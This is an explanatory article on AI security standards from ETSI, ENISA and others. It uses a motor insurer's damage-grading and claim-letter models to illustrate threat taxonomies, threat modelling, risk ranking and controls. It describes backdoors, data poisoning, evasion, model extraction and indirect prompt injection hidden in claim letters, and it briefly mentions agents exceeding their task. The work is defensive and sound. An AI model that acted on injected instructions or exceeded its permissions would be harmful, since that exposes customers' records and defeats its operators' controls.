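# Security standards for AI systems: classifying threats, tracing data and models, and security testing

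## What AI security standards are and who writes them

AI security standards are published documents that describe how someone can make an AI system fail or leak information, and what the people who build, buy or assess such systems should do about it. Standards bodies, cybersecurity agencies and national laboratories write them. They cover the work roughly in the order an engineer does it: listing the threats, tracing the training data, verifying the model, testing it and judging the result. Much of the European material comes from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, best known for mobile phone standards from GSM to 5G. ETSI publishes more than 2,500 standards a year, according to *Standards, Specifications and Reports*, its guide to its document types.

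The definition of AI is less settled. A draft of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024) lists nine definitions from governments, international bodies and cloud companies. Some describe AI as a field of computer science, others as a set of technologies or a "machine-based system". The disagreement matters little for security work because the documents deal almost entirely with machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

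### Training and using a model

Suppose a motor insurer wants to grade damage to cars from customers' photographs. It downloads an image model that another organisation has trained on general pictures, and adapts it using its own archive of claims, in which human assessors have marked each photograph as light damage, moderate damage, severe damage or a write-off. This is an ordinary set-up.

A model is a mathematical function. Write it f(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for the weights, the learned numbers (often many millions) that fix what the function does. Here x is a photograph, in the form of a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel. The output is a score for each of the four grades, and the highest score wins. Training sets the weights. Given n photographs x₁ … xₙ and the assessors' grades y₁ … yₙ, the training program computes the average error

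L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where ℓ, the loss function, is large when the model gives the right grade a low score. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step, usually on small batches of photographs, until the accuracy is acceptable. Training that starts from somebody else's finished weights, as the insurer's does, is called fine-tuning.

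ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) divides the life of a machine-learning system into nine stages, from data acquisition to updates, and treats training as the most critical because it establishes the system's baseline behaviour. The insurer then tests the model on photographs kept out of training. Once deployed, the model applies the same arithmetic to new photographs, normally with its weights fixed. This use of a finished model is called inference.

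The insurer's second model, which it rents from a supplier, reads claim letters. It is a language model, a function that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next word fragment. Software produces sentences by repeatedly choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and running the function again. The insurer sends the supplier a single text containing both its own instructions and the customer's letter, and gets back a summary for the claims handler. The assistant built on this model can also look up the customer's policy.

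The insurer therefore holds the weights of one model and sees only the inputs and outputs of the other. ETSI calls these two positions full knowledge and zero knowledge, and applies the terms to attackers as well as testers. The insurer has to secure the whole AI system, which consists of both models and the databases, web forms, access rights and claims staff around them.

### What changes for security

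An auditor of a conventional claims program can read its source code, compare its outputs with a written specification, and ask the developers to correct faulty lines, but none of these steps works unchanged on the damage grader.

A model can be flawed even if its training code is correct. If someone has labeled a large share of the write-offs in the archive as light damage, the trained model will tend to underestimate the damage to wrecks, and reviewing the code won't reveal why. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) therefore concludes that security testing should cover the data behind the AI component as well as the component itself. In its problem statement, ETSI notes that careless collection can degrade a data set by accident, and that deliberate tampering is hard to detect because training sets are very large and often come from many sources.

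Testers also need to know the right answer. A program that calculates premiums can be checked against the insurer's tariff, but no document gives the correct grade for every possible photograph. The insurer has its assessors' grades for the photographs in its archive, but not for new ones, which is why it wanted a model. ETSI calls this the test oracle problem. A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a test case has passed or failed. Security tests make the problem harder because they often alter the input on purpose. If a tester darkens a photograph and the grade falls from severe to moderate, someone has to decide whether the darker picture still shows severe damage.

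Some systems also keep learning while they are in use. ETSI points out that such a system can give different predictions for the same input at different times, and that a security property that held during testing can degrade later. The insurer avoids this problem by freezing the weights between updates, but every update produces a new model that the old test results don't cover.

AI models also have to be repaired differently from conventional software. A programmer can fix an ordinary programming error by rewriting the lines that contain it and leaving the rest alone. When the damage grader misjudges photographs taken in the rain, the error arises from very many weights acting together, so there is no line to rewrite. The insurer can collect better photographs and retrain the model, fine-tune the existing one further, or put a filter in front of it. Retraining may spoil grades that the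 old model got right. It also gives attackers a new opportunity. ETSI warns that compromised updates to a model's parameters can damage the system even if the original was sound.

An AI system contains plenty of ordinary software, and ETSI wants engineers to treat vulnerabilities in it as they would in any other system. ETSI examined each stage of a model's life and found difficulties specific to machine learning in data, training, testing, deployment and upgrades, but none in model design or the software build. Patching and access control remain necessary because an attacker who can overwrite the model's weights file needs to know very little about machine learning.

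### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally describe what they protect under three headings, and ETSI's problem statement keeps them.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at information. The damage grader can leak information even if nobody breaks into the archive. An outsider who studies the scores the model returns for a photograph may be able to infer that the photograph was in the training data, and therefore that the car's owner once made a claim.

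Integrity means that information and the methods that process it are accurate and complete. If a fraudster alters a few pixels in a picture of a scratched door so that the model grades the damage as severe, that is an attack on integrity, even though the software ran exactly as its developers intended.

Availability means that authorised users can use a system when they need it. If an attacker slips so many false labels into the insurer's next update that the new grader is useless, the claims handlers have to go back to grading by hand.

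ETSI defines availability more broadly than most engineers would. It places data poisoning under integrity at the collection stage but under availability at the training stage. It also counts inputs that make a model miss its specification as an availability problem, because the user then lacks the required function. Taken literally, that reasoning would make almost any wrong answer an outage. A more useful test for the insurer is whether it still has a usable service. A few manipulated grades are an integrity failure, and the failure extends to availability if staff have to switch the grader off.

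### Kinds of document and their force

People use the word "standard" loosely for documents that differ widely in authority. EU Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory" (quoted in a brochure from 3GPP, a partnership of telecommunications standards bodies). Even a full standard is therefore voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract gives it more force.

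ETSI's own documents differ in what they contain and in who has to agree to them. The letters at the front of the number give the type, as ETSI explains in its guide to the numbering:

- A group report (GR) contains only information. An industry specification group, a body that ETSI members form around a topic, approves it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) carries the usual disclaimer that it represents the views of the members who took part and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.
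- A technical report (TR) contains explanatory material. The technical committee that drafted it approves it.
- A technical specification (TS) contains technical requirements. The drafting committee alone approves it here too, which makes it quick to issue.
- A European Standard (EN) needs the approval of the European national standards organisations, and national bodies then adopt it as their own. Slovenia, for instance, published EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a national standard in January 2026.

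ETSI's technical reports and technical specifications differ in the verbs they may use. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" expresses a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The problem statement and the report on security testing are both technical reports, and the list of permitted verbs at the front of each omits "shall". The list in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a technical specification, includes it. A supplier who tells the insurer that its product "complies with" the testing report has therefore promised very little, since the report sets no requirements. ETSI also does not warrant that its documents are technically accurate or sufficient.

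Some European Standards are harmonised, which means that a standards body wrote them at the European Commission's request to supply the technical detail behind the general requirements of an EU law. Once the Commission has published the reference of a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show in another way that its product meets those requirements. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards, because they are the only European standardisation organisations that Regulation 1025/2012 recognises (ETSI, 2023).

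Internationally, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards that national standards bodies vote on. These are also voluntary, but buyers often write them into contracts, and independent auditors certify firms against some of them. The work overlaps with ETSI's. A 2024 fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists an ISO/IEC project on testing AI systems and ETSI's report on security testing as under way at the same time. ETSI's draft survey of the field describes insularity among such bodies as common. This makes it harder for an insurer to find one agreed test procedure.

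The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes frameworks and taxonomies for AI. These are guidance, and private firms don't have to follow them unless a customer or regulator requires it.

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, advises EU institutions and member states, studies threats, and drafts cybersecurity certification schemes for the Commission to adopt. It does not set standards. ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) examines standards that other bodies write. ENISA's advice can still influence those bodies. When ETSI (2021) announced its first report on countermeasures, it described them as addressing threats identified in ENISA's threat landscape and ETSI's own problem statement.

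### ETSI's group on securing AI

ETSI began work on AI security in 2019 with an Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI). ETSI's *Liaison statement* records a meeting on 23 October 2019 and gives the new group three aims: to protect AI systems from attack, to counter attacks that use AI, and to use AI in defence. In his talk *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Scott Cadzow (2025), chair of the committee that succeeded the group, recalled that at the outset there was no common understanding of what an attack on AI was. The group published its problem statement in December 2020 and further reports until 2023.

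By then the group's status had become an obstacle, because under ETSI's rules an industry specification group cannot work on anything that a Commission standardisation request covers, and the EU's AI Act was about to bring such requests. In October 2023, near the end of the group's second term, ETSI (2023) announced that the group had proposed to close and transfer its work to a technical committee, TC SAI, which could contribute to the requests directly. The committee first met on 4 December 2023, when it elected Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items, some of them inherited (ETSI, 2023).

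The move did not bring the role ETSI had hoped for. In May 2025 Cadzow told a workshop in Poland that the Commission had not invited ETSI to answer the AI Act request, which had gone to CEN and CENELEC. He maintained that ETSI's output was still valid for the Act. By his count, the committee had issued 16 publications by then. Its most prominent document so far is EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements. ETSI announced its publication on 14 January 2026, according to the committee's web page, *TC SAI*.

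Many of the committee's publications are old reports reissued under new numbers. Others began as drafts in the industry group, which closed before it could publish them.

| Subject | Industry group | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001 | TS 104 050 (March 2025) |
| Data supply chain security | GR SAI 002 (August 2021) | TR 104 048 (January 2025) |
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004 (December 2020) | TR 104 221 (January 2025) |
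| Mitigation strategy | GR SAI 005 (2021) | TR 104 222 (July 2024) |
| Explicability and transparency | GR SAI 007 (2023) | TS 104 224 (2025) |
| Deepfakes | GR SAI 011 (2023) | TR 104 062 (July 2024) |
| Traceability of AI models | draft only | TR 104 032 (February 2024) |
| Security testing of AI | draft only | TR 104 066 (July 2024) |

ETSI states explicitly that the problem statement "updates and replaces" its predecessor and that the threat ontology "updates and extends" the older text. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* lists the group's reports on explicability and deepfakes for republication by the committee. For data supply chain security and mitigation strategy, the link is inferred from the shared title and subject. The ontology and the work on explicability also changed from reports to specifications.

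ETSI also fell behind schedule. In the activity report, it promised new editions of four reports for 2024. Two of them, on deepfakes and on a framework for proofs of concept, appeared that year. The third, on explicability, appeared in 2025. In May 2025, Cadzow still listed the fourth, on the security of AI computing platforms, as work in progress.

Some documents still use the old numbers, including some of ETSI's own. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) refers readers to GR SAI 004 for the threats it addresses, because the replacement for GR SAI 004 came out six months later. If the insurer finds a GR SAI number in a supplier's contract, it should look for the successor and compare the two texts before relying on either.

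## Classifying the threats and building a threat model

A threat model is a written account of who or what could harm a system, how the harm could happen, and which threats to deal with first. Engineers write it before they choose tests and controls because it determines what those must cover. If an insurer leaves forged photographs out of its threat model, nobody is likely to test for them.

In its threat ontology, ETSI defines a threat as the potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or an organisation. A threat consists of an asset, a threat agent and a harmful action that the agent takes against the asset. ETSI defines a vulnerability as a weakness that one or more threats can exploit. In the insurer's case, the archive of graded photographs is an asset, a bribed assessor is a threat agent, and marking scratched doors as write-offs is the harmful action. The vulnerability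 might be that any assessor can change old grades without a colleague's approval.

Few engineers would think of every attack on their own, so several organisations publish taxonomies, which are lists of threats sorted into classes. The taxonomies use different sorting criteria, and a threat with its own heading in one may be missing from another.

### The main classes

Most of the taxonomies deal with some selection of the following threats.

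- Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker may want the model to fail generally or only on certain inputs.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing. The example in ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) is a surveillance system whose training data links a certain pixel pattern to the label "policeman". A gunman wearing that pattern on his T-shirt can then walk past the camera without raising an alarm.
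- Evasion means changing an input to a finished model so that its output is wrong. The attacker leaves the model itself alone. Such an input is an adversarial example.
- Model extraction means rebuilding a model, or part of it, from its answers to queries. The attacker gets a copy without paying for the training, and can practise other attacks on it.
- Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Model inversion goes further and recovers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs.
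- Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives inside material the model reads, such as a claim letter.
- In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component that the system's builder takes from outside, such as a data set, a pre-trained model or a software library.
- Denial of service makes a system slow or unavailable. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) includes the "sponge example", an input that an attacker designs to take the model as long as possible to process.
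- Misuse means turning a working AI system to a harmful purpose. ETSI gives the case of a speech generator that a criminal uses to get past a voice-recognition check.
- Accidental failure needs no attacker. Careless labelling or a wrong setting can do the same damage as sabotage.

Model inversion has no settled meaning, even within ETSI. The definition above follows EN 304 223, which ties the term to information about the training data. In the problem statement, ETSI uses it for finding the input that led to a given prediction, whether or not that input was in the training data. For the damage grader, the first meaning covers photographs in the archive, while the second could also cover a photograph a customer has just uploaded, so a contract that mentions model inversion should define it.

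### ETSI's two schemes

In its problem statement, ETSI sorts deliberate attacks into four types: poisoning, input attacks (its other name for evasion), backdoors and reverse engineering. Most of these differ in when the attacker acts. Poisoning happens only during training, and evasion only once the model is in use. A backdoor requires action at both times, because someone has to plant it and later present the trigger. Reverse engineering covers model extraction, and ETSI treats membership inference and inversion as closely related to it.

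Poisoning in this scheme includes tampering with the learning process as well as the data. ETSI's example is federated learning, in which several parties train models on their own private data and a central program combines the results. A dishonest participant can distort the combined model without anyone else seeing the data behind it. ETSI also counts replacing the finished model file as poisoning, though it concedes that this resembles a traditional cyberattack. Such a broad class makes it harder to assign controls, since locking down the insurer's weights file would prevent a swap but would not protect against false grades in the archive.

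ETSI also classifies attacks by whether the attacker has full, partial or zero knowledge of the system. An attacker with partial knowledge sees the inputs and outputs but has only a limited understanding of the internal design. This case matters to the insurer because it built its damage grader by fine-tuning a model that anybody can download. A fraudster who guesses which model it used can experiment on a similar model to the grader.

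In the threat ontology, ETSI (2025) groups attacks by whether the attacker wants the model to do the wrong thing (evasion), learn the wrong thing (poisoning and backdoors) or reveal information it should not (extraction, membership inference and inversion). This scheme is the easiest to explain to a manager, but it is too coarse for choosing tests.

The ontology also records how threats relate to one another. An ordinary taxonomy is a tree whose only relation is "is a", as in "forgery is a manipulation" and "manipulation is a threat". ETSI points out that such a tree does not easily express an attack with several steps. For instance, an attacker often has to intercept data before posing as an authorised user. An ontology therefore adds other relations, each written as a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "threat agent enacts threat".

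The insurer can use this idea without any special notation. ETSI observes that access to a model, or to an approximation of it, enables many evasion and poisoning attacks, so an attacker may steal a model to prepare for one of these attacks. If the insurer draws an arrow from extraction to evasion instead of listing them in separate rows, it can see that limiting how often outsiders query the damage grader also makes evasion harder.

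In the ontology, AI can be an attacker as well as a target. ETSI requires users of the ontology to model a hostile AI agent as a special kind of threat agent that can observe the effect of its attack, react and learn. It argues that AI changes only the likelihood of an attack, not its impact. That is true of a single forged claim, but a gang that can produce a thousand forged photographs overnight could cost the insurer far more than a gang with one skilled forger, and ETSI itself expects AI to increase the scale of attacks. The insurer should therefore estimate how many attempts it will face in a year, not just whether it will face one.

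### ENISA's two lists

ENISA began its 2020 report with the things that need protecting. It sorts assets into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. "Actors" are the people and firms involved, and "artefacts" include data schemas, test cases and governance policies. ENISA then identifies 74 threats under eight headings taken from its general threat taxonomy:

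- nefarious activity and abuse
- eavesdropping, interception and hijacking
- physical attacks
- unintentional damage
- failures or malfunctions
- outages
- disasters
- legal threats

For each threat, ENISA names the affected assets and says whether confidentiality, integrity or availability is at stake.

ENISA's list of 74 threats is broad but untidy. At least four entries describe some form of evasion, so an engineer who treated every entry as a separate threat would count some threats several times. The list puts membership inference under "elevation of privilege", a term security engineers normally use for gaining unauthorized access rights. It also includes dependence on a single supplier, although ENISA admits that this is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

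Some of the repetition is useful, however. Ten of the 19 entries under unintentional damage also appear under nefarious activity because, as ENISA explains, the same threat can arise by accident or on purpose. For example, an assessor can put the wrong grade into the archive because they are tired or because they were bribed. A second opinion on a sample of photographs may catch the error in either case, but a background check will help only with bribery.

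The 2021 report is much narrower. ENISA reduced the field to six threats and seven sub-threats:

- evasion, with attacks that exploit inside information about the model as a sub-threat
- oracle attacks, in which someone sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, and which include extraction, membership inference and inversion
- poisoning, with the changing of labels as a sub-threat
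- disclosure of the model or of its data, each of which is a sub-threat
- compromise of the application's components, such as an open-source library
- failure or malfunction, with human error, denial of service and unreported security incidents as sub-threats

ENISA marks the stages of a model's life at which each threat can occur, lists the vulnerabilities that enable it, and proposes 37 security controls. This makes the report more practical than its predecessor, but it has two large gaps. It does not analyse threats to the supporting infrastructure, and it excludes cases where a model isn't accurate enough for the conditions in which it is used. For example, the 2021 list does not cover the insurer's damage grader misjudging photographs taken in heavy rain.

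### Where the taxonomies disagree

The table compares these four schemes. "None" means that the scheme has no class or entry for the threat.

| Threat | ETSI problem statement | ETSI ontology | ENISA 2020 | ENISA 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Own class, along with tampering with algorithms and model files | "Learn" | Several overlapping entries | Own class |
| Backdoor | Own class | "Learn" | Separate entries for training data and for models | Part of poisoning |
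| Evasion | Own class | "Do" | Several overlapping entries | Own class |
| Model extraction | Part of reverse engineering | "Reveal" | Part of model confidentiality | Part of oracle attacks |
| Membership inference, inversion | Deployment issues related to reverse engineering | "Reveal" | Membership inference under elevation of privilege | Part of oracle attacks |
| Prompt injection | None | None | None | None |
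| Supply chain | A route for other attacks | A route for other attacks | Entries for data brokers, frameworks and third-party models | Own class for components |
| Denial of service | An effect of other attacks | An effect of other attacks | Own entry, plus a category for outages | Part of failure or malfunction |
| Misuse of AI | Separate chapter | AI as a threat agent | None | None |
| An organisation's own AI agent exceeding its task | None | None | None | None |
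| Accidental failure | A design challenge | Overconfident users only | Two categories | Own class, except poor accuracy |

Some of these differences affect what an engineer would do. ENISA's 2021 report classifies backdoors as a form of poisoning, which might lead the insurer to look for them only in its own training data. ETSI classifies them separately because a model can inherit a backdoor from another model without any poisoned data. ETSI's division suits the insurer better because the insurer started from someone else's weights. ETSI adds that fine-tuning on local data does not necessarily remove the effects of poisoning in the original model.

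The line between accident and attack also varies from one document to another. ETSI describes a chatbot that its makers launched on a social network in 2016 and withdrew after internet trolls manipulated it into sending offensive messages. ETSI discusses the episode under bias and regards many such problems as matters of wider societal security. The episode would also fit ENISA's definition of poisoning, in which an attacker alters data or a model to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. A company that follows ETSI's classification might send the case to whoever handles fairness, and its security team might never hear of it.

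The largest gap concerns language models. None of the four schemes has a class for prompt injection, or for an organisation's own agent (a language model that can take actions through other software) doing more than its owner intended. ENISA wrote its lists in 2020 and 2021, before language-model assistants were common in business. The 2025 editions of ETSI's problem statement and ontology kept the older classes. The introduction to ETSI's EN 304 223 does mention indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from traditional software.

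Three other collections help fill the gap. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and covers generative models as well as classifiers. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the successive steps of an attack, sorted into tactics (the attacker's immediate aims) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). OWASP, a foundation best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, publishes similar lists for applications built on language models and for agents. The entries on these lists include prompt injection and excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or freedom than its task needs.

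ETSI EN 304 223 refers readers to all three organisations for threat modelling, but a company can conform to the standard without following their guidance. The standard cites the 2023 edition of the NIST document, and the insurer should use the 2025 edition instead.

### Starting the model: assets and data flows

Provision 5.1.3-1 of ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers and system operators to "analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". It recommends, but does not require, that threat modelling include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Its examples do not include evasion, backdoors, extraction or prompt injection, although another provision requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks in general.

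The insurer holds three of ETSI's roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator puts one to use. The insurer is both, because it fine-tunes the damage grader and deploys it. It is also a data custodian, because it controls the claims archive. The language model has an outside developer, but the insurer operates the assistant and has to analyse the threats to it.

ENISA proposes five steps for the analysis: set the security objectives, map the system, identify the assets, identify the threats to them, and look for vulnerabilities. Its own report only partly carries out the last step, because vulnerabilities depend on the particular system. The insurer also needs to rank the threats and choose controls. SPATIAL's *Security threat modeling for AI-based systems*, from an EU-funded research project, likewise starts with the valuable assets and then identifies the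 threats and vulnerabilities that affect each one.

ETSI requires the inventory of assets to include the connections between them. Using ENISA's categories, the insurer might list:

- data: the graded photographs, the test photographs, claim letters and policy records
- models: the downloaded weights and each fine-tuned version
- actors: assessors, engineers, claims handlers and the language-model supplier
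- processes: grading, fine-tuning and updating
- environment and tools: the training machine, software libraries, the web form and the link to the policy database
- artefacts: test cases, access rules and the insurer's written instructions to the assistant

The instructions given to an AI assistant are easy to overlook when building a threat model. ENISA's 2020 list does not include them, but ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail of prompts, models and data sets.

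The next step is to draw how data moves. The insurer downloads weights from a public site to its training machine. Customers send photographs through the web form to the damage grader, and the grade goes to a claims handler and influences the payment. After settling a claim, the insurer adds the photograph and the final grade to the archive for the next round of training. Claim letters go to the outside supplier with the insurer's instructions and anything the assistant has found in the policy database, and a summary comes back to the handler.

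The drawing shows two things that the inventory doesn't. First, a customer who uploads a photograph today is also supplying next year's training data. ETSI notes more generally that one person can be both a consumer of a service and a provider of its training data. Second, the assistant processes an untrusted letter while it has access to confidential records.

### Describing the attackers

For each point where outside data enters, the insurer writes down who might exploit it and what they want, know and can reach. ENISA lists cybercriminals, insiders, state-sponsored groups, terrorists, hacktivists, unskilled attackers using ready-made tools, and competitors. It does not rank them by likelihood, because likelihood depends on the sector. A motor insurer can reasonably concentrate on fraud, insiders and data theft.

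A fraudulent customer who wants a larger payment can upload photographs and write letters, but sees little more than the outcome of the claim. Someone who has downloaded the same public model as the insurer has partial knowledge of the damage grader. A dishonest assessor may know nothing about machine learning, but can change the grades used to train the damage grader. The public model's publisher has no access to the insurer's network, but knows the original weights in full and could have planted a backdoor before the insurer found the file. The insurer should also include employees who make mistakes in its threat model, because ENISA counts people who accidentally corrupt a data set as insiders.

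For the altered picture of a scratched door, a complete entry in the threat model would list the source (a customer), the knowledge (partial), the access (the web form) and the goal (an overpayment). If the entry were just "adversarial examples", readers could not tell which input to protect or what a successful attack would cost.

The insurer can find further entries by checking each arrow in its drawing against every row of the comparison table. Prompt injection matters most for the arrow that carries claim letters. Poisoning and accidental failure both apply where photographs flow back into the archive.

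### Ranking the threats

A common way to rank threats is to score each for likelihood, L, and impact, I, and multiply the two:

R = L × I

Suppose the insurer uses scales from 1 to 3. For likelihood, 1 means the insurer doesn't expect the event in the coming year, 2 means the event is plausible, and 3 means the insurer expects it. For impact, 1 means a limited loss, 2 means many wrong payments, a long interruption or a leak affecting some customers, and 3 means a large leak or a model the insurer has to withdraw. The scores below are illustrative and assume the insurer has no special controls yet.

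| Rank | Threat | Source, knowledge and access | L | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text in a claim letter makes the assistant disclose other customers' records or misreport the claim (indirect prompt injection) | Anyone who can send a letter; zero knowledge | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2= | Artificial pictures show damage that never happened (misuse of an image generator) | Customers; no knowledge of the grader needed | 3 | 2 | 6 |
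| 2= | Wrong grades or too few pictures of some cars distort the grader (accidental failure) | No attacker | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4= | Small changes to a real photograph raise its grade (evasion) | Customers who have studied the public model; partial knowledge | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4= | The language-model service fails or changes without warning (outage) | No attacker needed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6= | The downloaded model contains a backdoor (supply chain) | The publisher, or someone who replaced the file | 1 | 3 | 3 |
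| 6= | Someone plants false grades in the archive (data poisoning) | An insider with write access | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | An outsider finds out whose photographs were in the archive, or what they showed (membership inference, inversion) | A user who can send many queries and see the scores | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | A competitor copies the grader from its answers (model extraction) | A user who can send many queries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

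Prompt injection ranks first because a letter takes almost no effort to write and, in this example, the assistant's login gives access to the whole policy database. Artificial pictures rank above evasion because an attacker can use them without knowing anything about the model. They also need a different response. Making the damage grader more resistant to evasion would not help, because it may already be right that a forged picture shows a wreck.

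The three attacks that ETSI gives as examples in provision 5.1.3-1 rank sixth and eighth. If the insurer treated them as the complete list, it would miss its five highest-ranked threats. A hospital might well rank the threats in the opposite order, because revealing that a patient's scan was in a training set could disclose an illness.

Multiplying scores is crude because it can give a rare disaster the same rank as a frequent nuisance. The insurer should estimate losses in money where it can. Suppose evasion succeeds 40 times a year and costs €3,000 each time, or €120,000 a year, while a backdoor has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a €10 million loss in any year. The backdoor's average loss is €50,000 a year, less than half that of evasion, but a single €10 million loss might be more than the insurer can bear. ETSI allows for this judgement by requiring operators to choose controls in line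 with their organisation's tolerance for risk and with regard to considerations that include cost.

The insurer also needs to date the ranking, because under ETSI's standard it has to repeat the exercise when a new setting or configuration option brings new risks. Allowing the assistant to approve small payments would be such a change, since an attacker could then use a successful injection to move money.

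### Assigning controls

Each threat in the table needs a control and a person responsible for it. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work. If the insurer lets the assistant open only the policy for the claim it is handling, hostile letters will still arrive and may still fool the model, but the assistant can no longer open other customers' records. The likelihood stays at 3, the impact falls from 3 to 1, and the score falls from 9 to 3.

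Other provisions match threats further down the table. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, which applies to the downloaded image model. Developers who offer outside customers a programming interface to a model must apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of queries, which would slow both extraction and membership inference. ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, so the insurer should keep an earlier version of the archive and of the damage grader in case it discovers poisoning.

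ENISA's 2021 list of vulnerabilities helps with threats that no provision covers in detail. Under evasion, it lists "Using a widely known model allowing the attacker to study it" and inputs that the attacker controls completely, both of which apply to the damage grader. Some vulnerabilities appear under several threats. For example, outputs that reveal too much about the model are listed under evasion, oracle attacks and disclosure. The insurer could therefore make several attacks harder by showing customers a plain grade, or no grade, instead of the four scores.

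ENISA divides its 37 controls into organisational measures, ordinary technical measures and measures specific to machine learning. The distinction is useful because many of the insurer's best controls don't involve machine learning. The insurer can send someone to inspect the car before a large payment, have a second assessor regrade a sample of photographs, and keep enough trained staff to read letters when the language-model service is down.

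Some risks originate with the supplier. ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about threats that the developers cannot resolve, and operators to pass the information on to their users. If the supplier claims to follow EN 304 223, the insurer can ask for that information. The insurer should in turn warn its claims handlers that a summary may be false. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. If the rented model can read images but the insurer uses it only for text, blocking images removes one way for hidden instructions to reach the model. ETSI cautions that AI systems will retain a higher level of risk even after the controls are in place.

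### How well the lists match real attacks

Published taxonomies draw heavily on research, but ETSI acknowledges that many theoretical attacks are only of academic interest because attackers lack a motive or a reward. It also reports a growing number of practical attacks, especially ones that use generative AI or impersonate people.

Four of the six topics in ETSI's chapter on real-world uses and attacks concern forgeries produced by AI: deepfakes, imitation handwriting, artificial voices and fake conversations. The other two, ad-blocker attacks and malware obfuscation, concern fooling a model. In the threat ontology, ETSI adds the case of an energy company that lost $240,000 after software imitated a voice and convinced an employee to make a bank transfer. ETSI chose these examples, so they cannot show how common each kind of attack is. They also support placing artificial pictures above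 evasion in the insurer's ranking, however, and suggest that a taxonomy without misuse omits something that criminals already do.

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) systematically compared attacks from the research literature and the AI Incident Database with those in MITRE's ATLAS. It found vulnerabilities and types of threat that ATLAS did not then document. Convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images, were among the most frequent targets. The study also looked for vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and found the most prominent ones in repositories including TensorFlow, used for building models, and OpenCV, used for processing images.

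Both results matter to an insurer with an image model, but the vulnerabilities in common libraries are a more direct concern, because an insurer that uses one of those libraries may be exposed to its flaws even if nobody attacks the model itself. The number of attacks on convolutional networks partly reflects how often researchers chose to study them. The study dates from 2022, so it offers little evidence about language-model assistants.

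Opinion surveys are weaker evidence. ETSI cites a 2019 report by the research firm Forrester in which 86% of cybersecurity decision-makers were concerned about attackers using AI. That figure measures concern rather than actual attacks, and it relates more to the use of AI by attackers than to attacks on AI systems.

None of this evidence gives the chance that a particular insurer will suffer a particular attack in a year, which the likelihood score is supposed to express. The insurer's own records are a better guide. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions and recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies. After a year, the insurer will know how many claim letters it caught with instructions aimed at the assistant and how many artificial photographs it detected, and can replace some of its guesses.

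### Choosing a taxonomy

The right taxonomy depends on the task. ENISA's 2020 report suits the first inventory because it covers the widest range of assets and includes accidents, outages and legal problems. Its 2021 report is more useful when an engineer already has a threat in mind and wants to find the weaknesses that allow it and the controls that address them.

ETSI's problem statement helps a project manager see which threats belong to which stage of a model's life. The ontology's "do, learn, reveal" grouping suits a short explanation to a board, and its relations help when one attack enables another. NIST's taxonomy is a good source of shared vocabulary for contracts and test reports. A team that imitates attackers can plan its exercises around the steps in ATLAS, and the OWASP lists are a good starting point for developers of a language-model assistant.

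The insurer needs at least two of these lists. ENISA's 2020 categories would give it most of the inventory and help it remember accidental failures, but it would need OWASP's or NIST's list for prompt injection, which it ranks as its top threat. It should also record which edition of each list it used, so that an auditor can tell whether the insurer overlooked a missing threat or the list did not yet include it.

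## Tracing and protecting training data

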